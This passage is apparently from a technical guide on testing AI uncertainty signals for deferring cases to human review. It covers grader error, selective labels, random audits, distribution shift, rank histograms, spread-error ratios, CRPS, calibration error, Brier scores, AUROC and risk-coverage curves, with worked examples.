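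If the grader tends to make the same mistakes as the system, as another language model might, it will accept wrong answers that the system gave with high confidence. The uncertainty signal will then look more reliable than it is.

If the grader's error rates are known, the operator can solve the equation for e. An ASTM (2023) testing standard for samples with no defects allows such a correction only when those rates are well understood. When e is 1%, a small mistake in the rates matters. If the grader marks 1% of right outputs as wrong but the operator assumes 2%, the estimate of e falls from 1% to about zero.

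A second, blind review of some grades can measure the grader's errors. In *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026), reviewers rechecked 90 of 1,400 labels from an earlier audit of a cybersecurity benchmark, without seeing the original labels. They sampled more heavily from the categories where the audit had found problems. They changed two labels, or 2.2% of the sample, but the estimated error rate was 0.85% after weighting for the size of each category. They found no mistakes among 40 tasks that the audit had passed as sound, but this is consistent with an error rate of up to 7% in that category. For deferral, the most useful grades to recheck are those of confident outputs marked wrong, together with a random sample of confident outputs marked right.

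### Errors among accepted cases after release

Once a deferral rule is in use, people check only the deferred cases, so the rule determines which outcomes they learn. Statisticians call this the selective-labels problem. *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026) tested a system that accepted about 3,615 cases and deferred 1,385. About 861 of the deferred outputs were wrong, as were about 564 of the accepted ones. The researchers could count both because they had labels for all the cases. An operator who checked only the deferred cases would have found the 861 errors and missed the 564. The operator could have calculated the 62% error rate among deferred cases, but could not have inferred the rate among accepted cases from it.

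Auditing a random sample of accepted cases shows roughly how many contain undetected errors. If 200 audited cases contain no errors, the error rate may still be as high as about 1.5%, or 150 undetected errors among 10,000 accepted cases. The sample has to be random because reviewing only complaints and suspicious-looking cases will miss the errors that nobody notices.

Utah's plan for Doctronic moves toward such audits in stages. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), physicians approve every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy in the first phase, review every renewal soon afterwards in the second, and review only a random sample in the third. The first two phases provide a label for every renewal, before the selective-labels problem arises. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that physicians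 were still reviewing all renewals, though the company expected to switch to full automation soon. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) also requires monthly figures for how often physicians agree with the AI, separated into requests it accepted and those it denied. A combined figure could hide a high error rate among the acceptances.

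In *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026) use random audits to adjust the threshold continuously, to keep the share of the AI's errors that escape review at a target α. A person reviews every case with confidence below the threshold, and each case above it with a small probability γ. Each error found below the threshold lowers the threshold by ηα, where η is a chosen step size. Each error found in a random audit raises it by η(1 − γ − α)/γ. With γ = 5% and α = 10%, the upward step is 17η and the downward step is 0.1η, because each error found in a 5% audit represents about 20 errors above the threshold.

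The guarantee does not require calibrated confidence or a stable stream of cases. Gibbs and colleagues prove that the expected share of errors that escape differs from α by at most (1/η + 1/γ)/N, where N is the expected number of AI errors. If η and γ are both 0.05, the bound is 4 percentage points after 1,000 errors but 40 points after 100, so it is too loose to be useful for a system that rarely errs. For such systems they offer a different target, escaped errors as a share of all cases, with a margin that shrinks as cases accumulate. Both versions assume that the human auditor is always right. They also control only the average over the whole period, so many errors can escape just after a sudden change.

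### Changes in the cases or the system

Distribution shift is a difference between the cases in the test and those the system handles later. In the simplest kind, only the case mix changes. In the earlier example, five kinds of case, A to E, had error rates of 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 60%, and signal Y gave every case a 27% risk. If kinds D and E grow from 20% to 30% of cases each, and A and B shrink to 10% each, the average error rate rises to 35.5%. Signal Y is then no longer calibrated, although the AI has not changed. A signal that gave each kind its own error rate would stay calibrated and would send more cases to review.

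Operators can monitor a change of this sort without knowing the correct answers by tracking the share of each kind of case, the distribution of the signal, the deferral rate and the disagreement among ensemble members. If the error rate within each kind has stayed the same, they can calculate the new overall error rate from the new shares.

Without labels, monitoring the case mix, the signal and the deferral rate cannot show whether the error rate for each kind of case has stayed the same. Suppose a clinic changes a form and the AI begins to misread one field, so that the error rate for one kind of case rises from 5% to 15% while the signal remains at 5%. All three readings would look normal. An alarm based on these readings may also reflect a harmless change.

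Random audits can detect a rise in the error rate among accepted cases, but small audits do so slowly. If the rate goes from 0.5% to 2%, the expected number of errors in a monthly audit of 200 cases rises from one to four. An alarm set to go off at four or more errors would do so in about 2% of months at the lower rate, and would fail to go off in 43% of months at the higher rate.

A known change to the system, including a change to its settings, calls for a new test before release because both the errors and the signal can change. In a true/false example from Miller, lowering a language model's sampling temperature, which controls the randomness of its answers, from 1 to 0 raises the expected score from 67% to 75%.

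| Change | What the operator should do |
|---|---|
| New model version | Run a full new test |
| New prompt, sampling settings or tools | Run a full new test, on fresh cases if the old ones guided the change |
| Different mix of familiar cases | Reweight the old results, and audit the subgroups that have grown |
| New kind of case, such as a river flow higher than any on record | Defer all such cases until a test covers them |
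| New threshold, same system and cases | Recalculate from the stored signals and grades, then confirm on new cases |

A new test can reuse old cases if neither the developers nor the model has learned from them. When a new version of the model gives the same output as the old one, the old grade still applies, so graders need to check only the outputs that differ. The operator must still record the uncertainty signal again for every case, because the new version can give the same answer with a different confidence, which can move the case across the deferral threshold.

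## Testing whether an ensemble's spread matches its errors

The rank histogram tests whether the true value behaves like one more member, as it does in a reliable ensemble. For each case, the tester sorts the M members from lowest to highest, finds where the true value falls among them, and adds one to that position's count. The M + 1 positions run from below all the members (rank 1) to above them all (rank M + 1).

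Suppose three networks estimate how many days a repair will take, and the tester has eight finished repairs.

| Repair | Members, sorted | Actual days | Rank of the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 6, 7 | 9 | 4 |
| 2 | 10, 12, 15 | 11 | 2 |
| 3 | 3, 5, 6 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 8, 9, 11 | 14 | 4 |
| 5 | 20, 22, 27 | 25 | 3 |
| 6 | 5, 7, 8 | 4 | 1 |
| 7 | 12, 13, 16 | 18 | 4 |
| 8 | 6, 9, 10 | 5 | 1 |

The counts for ranks 1 to 4 are 3, 1, 1 and 3. If the truth and the members came from the same distribution, the truth would be equally likely to take any of the M + 1 ranks, so the histogram would be flat over many cases. *Learning Probabilistic Filters with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) proves this for members drawn independently from the true distribution, provided the tester breaks ties at random.

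Even with a reliable ensemble, the true value sometimes falls outside the range of the members' predictions. With M members, the expected share of such cases is 2/(M + 1), which is half with three members and about 18% with ten. In the table, the true value falls outside the range for six of the eight repairs, but a reliable three-member ensemble would do as badly or worse about 14% of the time, so eight repairs are too few to show that this ensemble is unreliable.

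A U-shaped histogram, with too many truths at both ends, usually indicates underdispersion. A dome, with too many in the middle, indicates overdispersion, meaning the spread is too large for the errors. A slope indicates bias. For example, if the predictions are generally too high, the truth falls too often in the low ranks. When cases are deferred only if their spread exceeds a fixed threshold, underdispersion lets through errors in cases a person should have reviewed, and overdispersion causes needless referrals.

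### How a rank histogram can mislead

Hamill warns in *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* that a U shape can also come from conditional bias, which is bias that differs between kinds of case. Suppose a ten-member ensemble has the correct standard deviation of one day, but predicts one day too high for small repairs and one day too low for large ones. If the distributions are normal and both kinds of repair are equally common, about 34% of the true values will fall outside the range of the members, half at each end, instead of the 18% expected without the biases. Separate histograms for small and large repairs would slope in opposite directions. The remedy is to correct each bias without changing the spread.

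An unreliable ensemble can also produce a flat histogram. For example, a three-member ensemble could produce one if its spread is too large for familiar cases and too small for unfamiliar ones.

| | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 3 | Rank 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar cases | 15% | 35% | 35% | 15% |
| Unfamiliar cases | 35% | 15% | 15% | 35% |
| All cases, half of each kind | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

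The combined histogram is perfectly flat, but a deferral rule based on this spread would send too many familiar cases to human reviewers and accept confident errors on unfamiliar ones.

Bröcker (2008), in *On reliability analysis of multi-categorical forecasts*, therefore recommends sorting forecasts into groups by something known in advance and requiring a flat histogram in each group. He tried this on temperature forecasts, grouping them by their expected score, calculated as if each forecast's own probabilities were right. The forecasts with the best expected scores, which a deferral rule would accept, were the least reliable, with both bias and too little spread.

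Errors in the recorded outcomes also distort the histogram. If the workshop's records of repair times are off by a day or so, the recorded values scatter more widely than the real ones and fall outside the ensemble's range more often, which looks like underdispersion. A tester who knows the typical size of the recording error can add random noise of that size to each member before ranking.

### Bins, significance tests and related cases

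With few cases, a rank histogram with many bins looks uneven even if the ensemble is reliable. Heinrich (2020), in *On the number of bins in a rank histogram*, asked more than 15 statisticians to judge by eye whether 432 histograms were uniform, and used their answers to estimate how often people would wrongly reject a reliable ensemble. The estimated chance is above 33% with 100 cases and more than nine bins, or with 60 cases and more than six bins.

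Merging ranks into fewer bins helps, but the 11 ranks of a ten-member ensemble do not divide evenly into five bins, for example. Heinrich replaces each rank r with (r − 1 + U)/(M + 1), where M is the ensemble size and U is a random number between 0 and 1. The results lie between 0 and 1, and the tester can divide that range into any number of equal bins without making a flat histogram uneven.

A formal test should use the original ranks, because merging them discards information. The chi-square test is the usual choice. It adds up (observed count − expected count)²/expected count over all ranks. For the eight repairs the sum is 2.0, far below the 7.8 needed for significance at the 5% level with four ranks. The same proportions in 80 repairs would give 20, which is strong evidence against a flat histogram. *Forest-based methods and ensemble model output statistics for rainfall ensemble forecasting*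 (2017) uses a more specific test, developed from work by Jolliffe and Primo, for slopes, U or dome shapes, and waves.

These tests assume independent cases. *Assessing the reliability of ensemble forecasting systems under serial dependence* (Bröcker, 2018) points out that successive ranks are generally correlated and develops tests that allow for this. *On the Effect of Correlations on Rank Histograms* (Marzban, Wang and colleagues) describes a simulation in which the forecasts and observations came from the same distribution, but each value was correlated with the one before. In one run of 1,000 cases, the histogram had a clear slope, which a tester would have taken for bias. For real weather data, Marzban and colleagues resampled whole seasons to show how much each bar could vary by chance. An operator can likewise resample whole users or documents, as in the cluster bootstrap.

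### The spread-error ratio

The spread-error ratio compares the ensemble's spread with the root mean squared error of the ensemble mean. It therefore takes into account how far the truth lies from the members, which a rank histogram does not measure.

The expected value of this ratio follows from a short derivation. Suppose that in a given case the M members and the truth are independent draws from one distribution with variance σ². The truth varies around the distribution's mean with variance σ². The ensemble mean varies around it too, with variance σ²/M, because it averages only M draws. The expected squared difference between the truth and the ensemble mean is the sum of the two:

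expected squared error = σ² + σ²/M = σ² × (M + 1)/M.

The sample variance of the members, calculated with M − 1 in the denominator, has an expected value of σ². The tester averages this variance over all cases and takes the square root to get the spread. For a reliable ensemble, the error should then equal the spread times √((M + 1)/M), so the ratio is

spread-error ratio = √((M + 1)/M) × spread / root mean squared error,

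and its expected value is about 1. If ten members have a spread of 2.0 and the error is 4.2, the ratio is 1.049 × 2.0/4.2 = 0.50, and errors are about twice as large as the spread implies. The correction is small for large ensembles but matters for a handful of samples. It is 1% for 50 members, 15% for three and 22% for two.

The formula holds under exchangeability, a weaker assumption than independence. Exchangeability means that reordering the members and the truth does not change their joint distribution. *GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023), which presents an AI weather model, adds that a ratio below 1 indicates underdispersion only if the bias is small. A reliable ten-member ensemble with a spread of 2.0 has an expected squared error of 4.4. A constant bias of 2.0 adds 4.0 to this and lowers the ratio to 0.72 without changing the spread. The tester should therefore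 calculate the average signed error first and remove any clear bias before comparing spread and error.

Errors in the recorded truth have a similar effect. If the records for the same ten-member ensemble have a standard error of 1.5, the expected squared error rises from 4.4 to 6.65 and the ratio falls to 0.81. *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?* corrects for this by subtracting the variance of the recording error from the mean squared error before taking the ratio.

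Even without bias or recording errors, a ratio below 1 doesn't always mean the spread should grow. The same paper analyses an ensemble whose members exaggerate every departure from normal by a factor of two. Its formulas give a spread of 0.63 and an error of 1.00, in units of the truth's standard deviation, and the rank histogram is U-shaped. Halving each member's departure from normal makes the ensemble reliable, with spread and error both about 0.32. Adding noise to the members instead would bring the ratio to 1 and flatten the histogram, but would leave the error at about 1.00.

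### Binning cases by spread

An ensemble can have a ratio of 1 over all cases even if its spread is no larger in the cases with larger errors. Suppose four large ensembles each have a spread of 1 in half of their cases and 3 in the other half. The table gives the root mean squared error in each half.

| | Ensemble P | Ensemble Q | Ensemble R | Ensemble S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error where the spread is 1 | 1 | 2.24 | 3 | 2 |
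| Error where the spread is 3 | 3 | 2.24 | 1 | 6 |
| Spread-error ratio over all cases | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

P, Q and R have the same perfect ratio, but only P is reliable. Suppose an operator can review half of the cases and defers those with the larger spread. The error among accepted cases is then 1 for P, 2.24 for Q and 3 for R. With R, the operator would do better to defer the cases with the smaller spread. S, like signal X earlier, works for choosing which cases to review under a fixed budget, but the operator would have to double its spread before applying a threshold based on the size of the error.

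The most important test for deferral is therefore to sort the cases by spread, divide them into bins of equal size, and calculate the spread and error in each bin. If the error rises from bin to bin, the spread ranks the cases well. If the spread-error ratio is also close to 1 in every bin, the spread is the right size. In the repair example, the overall ratio is 0.78, but repairs 2 and 5 had the widest spreads and the smallest errors. The same pattern across hundreds of repairs would rule out using spread to decide which ones to defer.

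Spaeth and Roberts (2026), in *Ensemble size effects on conditional reliability estimates*, argue for this kind of test because people act on individual forecasts, so reliability on average is not enough. Each bin needs a fair number of cases because even a reliable spread predicts only the average error. If errors are normally distributed, 50 independent cases per bin are enough to estimate the average error to within about 20%, so six bins need 300 cases.

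Small ensembles make the relationship look weaker than it is. With few members, the spread is itself a noisy estimate, and the widest ensembles are partly those whose members happened to fall far apart. Their errors are then smaller than the spread suggests, and the errors of the narrowest ensembles are larger. Spaeth and Roberts show that if a tester fits a straight line to squared error against ensemble variance, the expected slope for a perfectly reliable ensemble is

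slope = V / (V + N),

where V is how much the true variance differs from case to case, measured as its own variance, and N is the average sampling noise in the estimated variance. In one of their simulated settings, where difficulty varies moderately between cases, the formula gives a slope of 0.24 for 11 members, 0.61 for 51 and 0.89 for 250. When difficulty varies more, the slope is closer to 1.

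The tester can estimate this expected slope from the members alone, without knowing the truth. If s² is the variance of the members in one case and the members are roughly normally distributed, the expected slope is about

1 − (average of 2s⁴/(M + 1)) / (variance of s² across cases).

An observed slope near this value means the ensemble is as good as its size allows, and the operator can improve the signal by adding members. A slope well below it indicates a fault that more members will not fix.

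Adjusting an ensemble so that its spread matches its error on average can also erase differences in spread between cases. *Assessing the ensemble spread-error relationship* (2014) examined temperature forecasts for the western United States and flow forecasts for the Brahmaputra River before and after statistical correction. The correction could make the spread as reliable as a perfect ensemble's, but the variation in spread then carried less information. In the extreme, every case would get the same spread, which would be as useless as signal Y for choosing which cases to defer.

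### Interval coverage

Many systems report an interval instead of the predictions of individual ensemble members. The interval's coverage is the share of cases in which it contains the truth, which should be 90% for a 90% interval. Testers can also build intervals from an ensemble. The range from the lowest to the highest of ten members' predictions should contain the truth in 9/11 of cases, or about 82%. With more members, the tester can use the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile as a 90% interval.

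*Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (Asch, Rossellini and colleagues, 2026) reports that three leading AI weather models mostly had coverage below the target over 2022 to 2024, although such models often score well on other measures. Coverage was even lower on days when the actual temperature or rainfall was extreme for the place and date. The drop on extreme days is harder to interpret because the researchers selected those days by their outcome. A forecaster who knows only the climate record and always gives its 5th to 95th percentile range is perfectly reliable, but that range contains no outcome above the 95th percentile. An operator should instead group cases by something known before the outcome, such as the width of the interval or the type of request.

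Useless intervals can also achieve the right coverage. A system could reach 90% by giving a very wide interval nine times out of ten and a very narrow one the tenth time. The interval score discourages this by adding a penalty for misses to the interval's width, so lower scores are better. For a 90% interval, the penalty is 20 times the distance between the truth and the nearer end. If the truth is 15, an interval from 8 to 12 scores 4 + 20 × 3 = 64, while an interval from 5 to 16 scores only its width of 11. *LLMs are Overconfident* (2025) recommends using a score of this type alongside coverage to evaluate intervals that language models state.

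### The continuous ranked probability score

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) judges the whole predicted distribution at once. Let F(z) be the predicted probability that the value is at most z. For a truth y, a perfect prediction would jump from 0 to 1 at y. The CRPS adds up the squared gap between the two curves:

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{z ≥ y})² dz,

where 1{z ≥ y} is 1 if z is at least y and 0 otherwise. Lower is better, and the score has the same unit as the prediction. For an ensemble, the integral reduces to

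CRPS = (average distance from the members to the truth) − ½ × (average distance between two members).

If an ensemble's three members predict 8, 10 and 12 and the true value is 15, their distances to the truth are 7, 5 and 3, which average 5. The distances between members add up to 16 over nine ordered pairs, including each member paired with itself, so their average is 1.78 and half of that is 0.89. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is the average distance to the truth minus this half, or 5 − 0.89 = 4.11.

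The fair CRPS corrects for ensemble size by leaving out the pairs of a member with itself. Half the average distance is then 16/(2 × 6) = 1.33, and the score is 3.67. The fair version estimates the score for infinitely many members from the same source, so it is the right one for comparing ensembles of different sizes. The ordinary version favours too little spread when there are few members, and with only one member it equals the absolute error. *Xaurora* (Walt, Kofinas and colleagues, 2026) uses the fair version to train an AI weather model with two members at a time. An operator judging how well a particular three-member ensemble performs as it stands should use the ordinary version.

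The average CRPS is strictly proper, meaning only the true distribution achieves the best expected score. But it combines accuracy and reliability in one number. An accurate ensemble with too little spread can score better than a reliable but vague one, so a good CRPS does not show that the spread is reliable enough to trigger deferral. The score is most useful for choosing between systems tested on the same cases, or for checking that a correction to the spread improved the predictions overall.

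### Numerical answers from language models

A tester can apply these tests to a language model by sampling ten answers to the same numerical question, converting them to the same unit, and treating them as the ensemble's members. Language models often repeat round numbers, so ties are common. If four of the ten samples are 50 and the true answer is also 50, the true answer could take any of five ranks, and the tester picks one at random.

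Questions about very different quantities need a common scale. Otherwise an error of a million in a city's population will outweigh every error in a list of building heights. Taking logarithms of the answers and true values, when all are positive, solves this for the spread-error ratio, the bins and the CRPS, because errors are then measured as proportions. The rank histogram stays the same, because logarithms preserve order.

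The tester should also measure the error of the answer the system will act on. The factor √((M + 1)/M) applies only to the mean of the members. If the system acts on a single sampled answer, that answer and the truth each have variance σ², so the expected error of a reliable ensemble is √2, or about 1.41, times the spread. A tester who overlooked this would wrongly conclude that a reliable ensemble is underdispersed.

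A language model can also state quantiles, such as the values it considers 10%, 50% and 90% likely to exceed the truth. Counting how often the truth falls below, between and above these values gives the counterpart of a rank histogram. The expected shares are 10%, 40%, 40% and 10%, rather than equal. The two middle shares add up to the coverage of the 80% interval. In *QuantSightBench* (2026), the best model's 90% intervals contained 79.1% of the true values.

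For stated intervals, the tester sorts cases into bins by interval width instead of ensemble spread. If the stated distribution is roughly normal, dividing the width of an 80% interval by 2.56 gives the distribution's standard deviation. This standard deviation describes the full distribution, not a sample, so the spread-error ratio needs no correction for ensemble size.

Asch and colleagues also show how to calculate the CRPS from quantiles. If q is the quantile for probability α and y is the truth, the score is 2(1 − α)(q − y) when y is below q and 2α(y − q) when y is above q. For example, a 90% quantile of 12 scores 5.4 if the truth is 15 but 0.6 if the truth is 9. The average score over many evenly spaced quantiles approximates the CRPS. Because no standard threshold separates a good CRPS from a bad one, *OpenEstimate* (2025) divides the language model's CRPS by that of a statistical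 estimate made from a small sample of real data.

Most of these tools are not meaningful for answers that are either right or wrong. Names and free-text answers have no order, so the truth has no rank among them. Coding the answers as 1 and 0 gives them an order, but with many ties. If seven of ten members are 1 and the truth is 1, its rank has to be picked at random from eight positions. The average of the coded answers also determines their spread, as in the seven-in-ten example earlier, so there is no separate spread to compare with the error. The CRPS still applies. When the outcome can only be 0 or 1, the integral reduces to (p − y)², where p is the predicted probability of a 1 and y is the outcome. The average of this over cases is the Brier score.

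## Testing probabilities and the ranking of errors

When an output is either right or wrong, the tester compares the stated probabilities with the outcomes, coded 1 for right and 0 for wrong. A small set of forecasts about mathematics can illustrate all the usual measures. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, an OpenAI model, to forecast its own success on open problems and then let it try to solve them.

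On August 12, 2026, the model listed 100 conjectures in geometric analysis, a field that studies curved spaces with the methods of calculus. Half were little known and half somewhat known. The model had to choose problems that it gave at least a 50% chance of solving, and it stated a probability for each. It then worked on all 100 until September 1 with access to the literature and numerical tools, and the researchers verified its proofs in the proof checker Lean. They left 13 problems out of the main analysis. Eight already had solutions when the model made its forecasts, three had no clear true-or-false form, and two omitted a condition from the original problem, which let the model give a correct but irrelevant answer. The model solved nine of the other 87, or 10.3%, compared with its mean forecast of 61.7%.

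This becomes a deferral problem if an institute leaves some conjectures to the AI and gives the rest to mathematicians. An accepted case is a conjecture left to the AI, and an error is a failed attempt.

### The reliability diagram

To draw a reliability diagram, the tester sorts cases into bins by forecast probability and plots the success rate in each bin against the bin's mean forecast. If the signal is calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence when the forecasts are probabilities of success. Khaitan and colleagues used five bins.

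| Forecast | Problems | Mean forecast | Solved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 2 | 0.048 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 1 | 0.053 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 3 | 0.176 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 3 | 0.375 |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0 | 0.000 |

All five points lie far below the diagonal, but they rise from left to right until the last, which is based on a single problem. Even in the bin with the highest success rate, where the model solved three of eight problems, the Wilson interval is 14% to 69%, below the mean forecast of 82.5%. The diagram is blank below 50% because the model chose the problems itself and kept only those it gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving, so readers cannot tell from it whether the model recognizes problems it will probably fail to solve.

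The diagram depends on the choice of bins. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021), in *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, criticize the usual choices as ad hoc and hard to reproduce, and let the data determine the bins instead. Their method starts with the success rate at each distinct forecast value. When a forecast has a lower success rate than the next lower forecast, the method merges the two, and it repeats this until the success rate never falls as the forecast rises. In the conjecture data, the model solved two of the four problems with a forecast of 0.85 and failed the only one with a forecast of 0.90. The method would merge these five into one bin with a success rate of 40%. Because it assumes that a higher forecast means a higher chance of success, it removes real reversals as well as accidental ones.

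### Expected calibration error and the choice of bins

The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average vertical distance from the diagonal:

ECE = Σ (n_k/N) × |p_k − o_k|,

where n_k is the number of cases in bin k, N is the total, p_k is the mean forecast and o_k is the success rate. The lowest bin of the conjecture data contributes 42/87 × 0.477 = 0.230, and all five add up to 0.513. Every bin errs in the same direction, so this equals the difference between the mean forecast and the overall success rate, and merging bins would not change it.

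The ECE is less stable when some forecasts are too high and others too low. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) warns that a bin can hide opposite errors. For example, a system might get 90 of 100 answers right at a confidence of 0.80, but only 80 of 100 right at a confidence of 0.90. If both groups fall in one bin, the mean confidence and the accuracy are both 0.85 and the ECE is zero, whereas with separate bins the ECE is 0.10. An operator who defers answers with a confidence below 0.85 would accept the worse group and defer the better one.

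Narrow bins have the opposite fault, because chance differences between confidence and accuracy in each bin count as miscalibration. If 1,000 answers each have a 90% chance of being right and a stated confidence of almost exactly 90%, the true ECE is close to zero, but the expected estimate is about 0.024 with ten bins of 100 answers and about 0.070 with 100 bins of ten. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) shows, for a squared version of the measure, that this bias disappears only if the number of bins grows more slowly than the number of cases. It cites a proposal to make the number of bins proportional to the cube root of the number of cases, so that doubling the bins requires eight times as many cases.

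Language models tend to state the same few confidence values, which can make the ECE sensitive to where the bin boundaries fall. In *Rescaling confidence* (2026), most of GPT-5.2's stated confidences on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, were values such as 90, 95 and 100. Going from 10 to 20 bins changed the ECE by up to about 13% of its value, because a shifted boundary moved a large group of answers into another bin. Treating each stated value as its own bin avoids this problem if enough answers share each value.

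A low ECE can also result from an easy test. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) points out that uniformly high confidence produces a deceptively low ECE when accuracy is high. A model that is right 97% of the time and always states 99% confidence has an ECE of only 0.02, but it is wrong three times as often as its stated confidence implies. Because its confidence is the same for every answer, it can't be used to distinguish wrong answers from right ones.

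Rare outcomes cause a related problem. Strong, Men and Noble (2025), in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, built a deferral system that reads medical reports for signs of a disorder. When few patients have the disorder, most of the probabilities are near zero, and the bins near zero dominate the ECE even if the few high probabilities are badly wrong. Strong and colleagues therefore give each bin 70% of its usual weight and divide the other 30% equally among the bins. This makes small bins count for more, even if they hold too few cases to be informative. In the conjecture data, it would raise the weight of the single problem forecast at 0.90 from 1.1% to 6.8%.

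### The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between forecasts and outcomes, so lower is better, and it is computed without grouping forecasts into bins. A forecast of 0.80 scores 0.04 if the model solves the problem and 0.64 if it fails. The forecasts for the 87 conjectures scored 0.351. Forecasting 0.50 for every problem would have scored 0.25, and forecasting 0.103 would have scored 0.093.

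The score alone does not reveal whether the forecasts were the wrong size or in the wrong order. Bins make it possible to split it into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

reliability = Σ (n_k/N) × (p_k − o_k)²

resolution = Σ (n_k/N) × (o_k − o)²

uncertainty = o × (1 − o),

where o is the overall success rate. The names are confusing. Reliability is a penalty here, so lower is better, and uncertainty refers to the outcomes, not to any signal. Both of the other terms are visible in the reliability diagram, as *Computerized prediction of intensive care unit discharge after cardiac surgery* explains. Reliability is the mean squared distance of the points from the diagonal, and resolution is their mean squared distance from a horizontal line at the overall success rate.

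For the conjectures, the lowest bin contributes 42/87 × (0.525 − 0.048)² = 0.110 to reliability. Adding up all five bins gives

| Part | Value |
|---|---|
| Reliability | 0.267 |
| Resolution | 0.010 |
| Uncertainty | 0.093 |
| Reliability − resolution + uncertainty | 0.350 |

The total differs slightly from the reported 0.351 because the published figures are rounded and the forecasts within a bin vary. About three quarters of the score comes from the gap between the forecasts and the success rate in each bin. Forecasts equal to each bin's success rate would have scored 0.083, only 0.010 better than forecasting 10.3% for every problem.

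Even this small resolution is partly due to chance. Success rates differ somewhat between bins of independent cases even when the forecasts carry no information, and with five bins and 87 cases these differences produce an expected resolution of about 0.004. More bins increase the apparent resolution, so a tester comparing two signals should use the same bins for both.

Choosing the signal with the lower Brier score can also be a mistake. Signal X, from the earlier example with five kinds of case, ranked the kinds perfectly but understated every risk by a factor of five. Its reliability is 0.073 and its resolution is 0.042, which gives a Brier score of 0.229. Signal Y gave every case a risk of 27%. Its reliability and resolution are both zero, and its Brier score is lower, at 0.197. An office with a fixed review budget would do far better with X.

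### AUROC

The AUROC measures only ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counted as half. The nine solved and 78 unsolved conjectures form 702 such pairs. Each of the three successes with forecasts in the 0.80s ranks above the 72 failures in lower bins and ties with the five in its own bin, so it scores 74.5 points. Counting the other successes the same way gives a total of 507.5 points, or 0.723 of the maximum. Khaitan and colleagues obtained 0.714 from the exact forecasts, which produce fewer ties.

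By this measure the forecasts contain useful information, even though the probabilities themselves were badly wrong. *CALIBER* (2026) reports AUROC together with ECE and the Brier score because the reverse can also happen, with confidence matching accuracy on average but failing to separate right answers from wrong ones. Signal Y, for example, has an ECE of zero and an AUROC of 0.5, while signal X has an ECE of 0.216 and an AUROC of 0.784.

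The evidence for good ranking in the conjecture study is much weaker than the evidence for overconfidence. One argument solved two linked problems and another solved three, so the nine successes represent about six separate ideas. Khaitan and colleagues resampled groups of related problems from a slightly larger set of 92 and obtained a 95% interval for the AUROC of 0.41 to 0.91, which includes 0.5, the value for guessing. They also set no fixed budget for each problem, so the model may have used more computation on the problems it rated highly, which would have made its forecasts look better. Overconfidence is less in doubt because the 95% interval for the success rate, 5.5% to 18.5%, is far below the mean forecast of 61.7%. That interval treats the problems as independent and would be wider if it allowed for the links between them.

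A high AUROC does not imply a low error rate among accepted cases, because AUROC does not depend on how common errors are. A third of the solved conjectures had forecasts of at least 0.80, against 7.7% of the unsolved ones. Accepting only conjectures with forecasts that high would leave a failure rate of 67%. If the AI could solve 90% of the conjectures and the forecasts for solved and unsolved ones kept the same distributions, the AUROC would not change, but the failure rate among accepted conjectures would be 2.5%.

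### Risk-coverage and sparsification curves

The risk-coverage curve shows the error rate among accepted cases for every possible threshold. The tester accepts cases one at a time, from most to least confident, and recalculates the error rate after each. The table gives six points on the curve for the conjectures. Its last column assumes a perfect ranking, with all nine solvable problems at the top.

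| Problems accepted | Number | Coverage | Failure rate | Failure rate with perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of 0.90 or more | 1 | 1% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.80 or more | 9 | 10% | 67% | 0% |
| 0.75 or more | 17 | 20% | 76% | 47% |
| 0.70 or more | 26 | 30% | 77% | 65% |
| 0.60 or more | 45 | 52% | 84% | 80% |
| All | 87 | 100% | 90% | 90% |

Random selection would give a flat line at 90%. The curve lies below that line except at its left end, where the only accepted problem is a failure. The left end of any risk-coverage curve is based on few cases, and a cautious operator would set the threshold there, so that is where the operator most needs a confidence interval.

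Strong and colleagues use another form of the same curve, called an accuracy-rejection curve. It shows the accuracy on the remaining cases as the most uncertain ones are deferred first, and it should rise as more cases are deferred. Their system predicts whether a patient has a disorder, so a probability near 0 is as confident as one near 1, and they measure certainty by the distance from 0.5. Sorting by the probability itself would put every confident "no" among the first cases to defer.

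For numerical predictions, the curve is usually called a sparsification curve. The tester removes cases step by step, starting with those that have the largest spread, and plots the root mean squared error of the cases that remain. For ensemble P from the previous section, the error falls from 2.24 to 1 by the time half the cases are removed, and for R it rises to 3. The spreads affect the curve only through their order, so it cannot show whether they are all too small by the same factor.

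Testers often compare the curve with an ideal one, made by removing the cases with the largest actual errors. No signal can be expected to reach that ideal. If P's errors follow a normal distribution, removing the half with the largest actual errors would leave an error of about 0.59. Removing the half with the largest spread leaves 1, even though P's spread is the true standard deviation of the error in every case. Part of the gap between the two curves is therefore due to chance, and no better signal could remove it.

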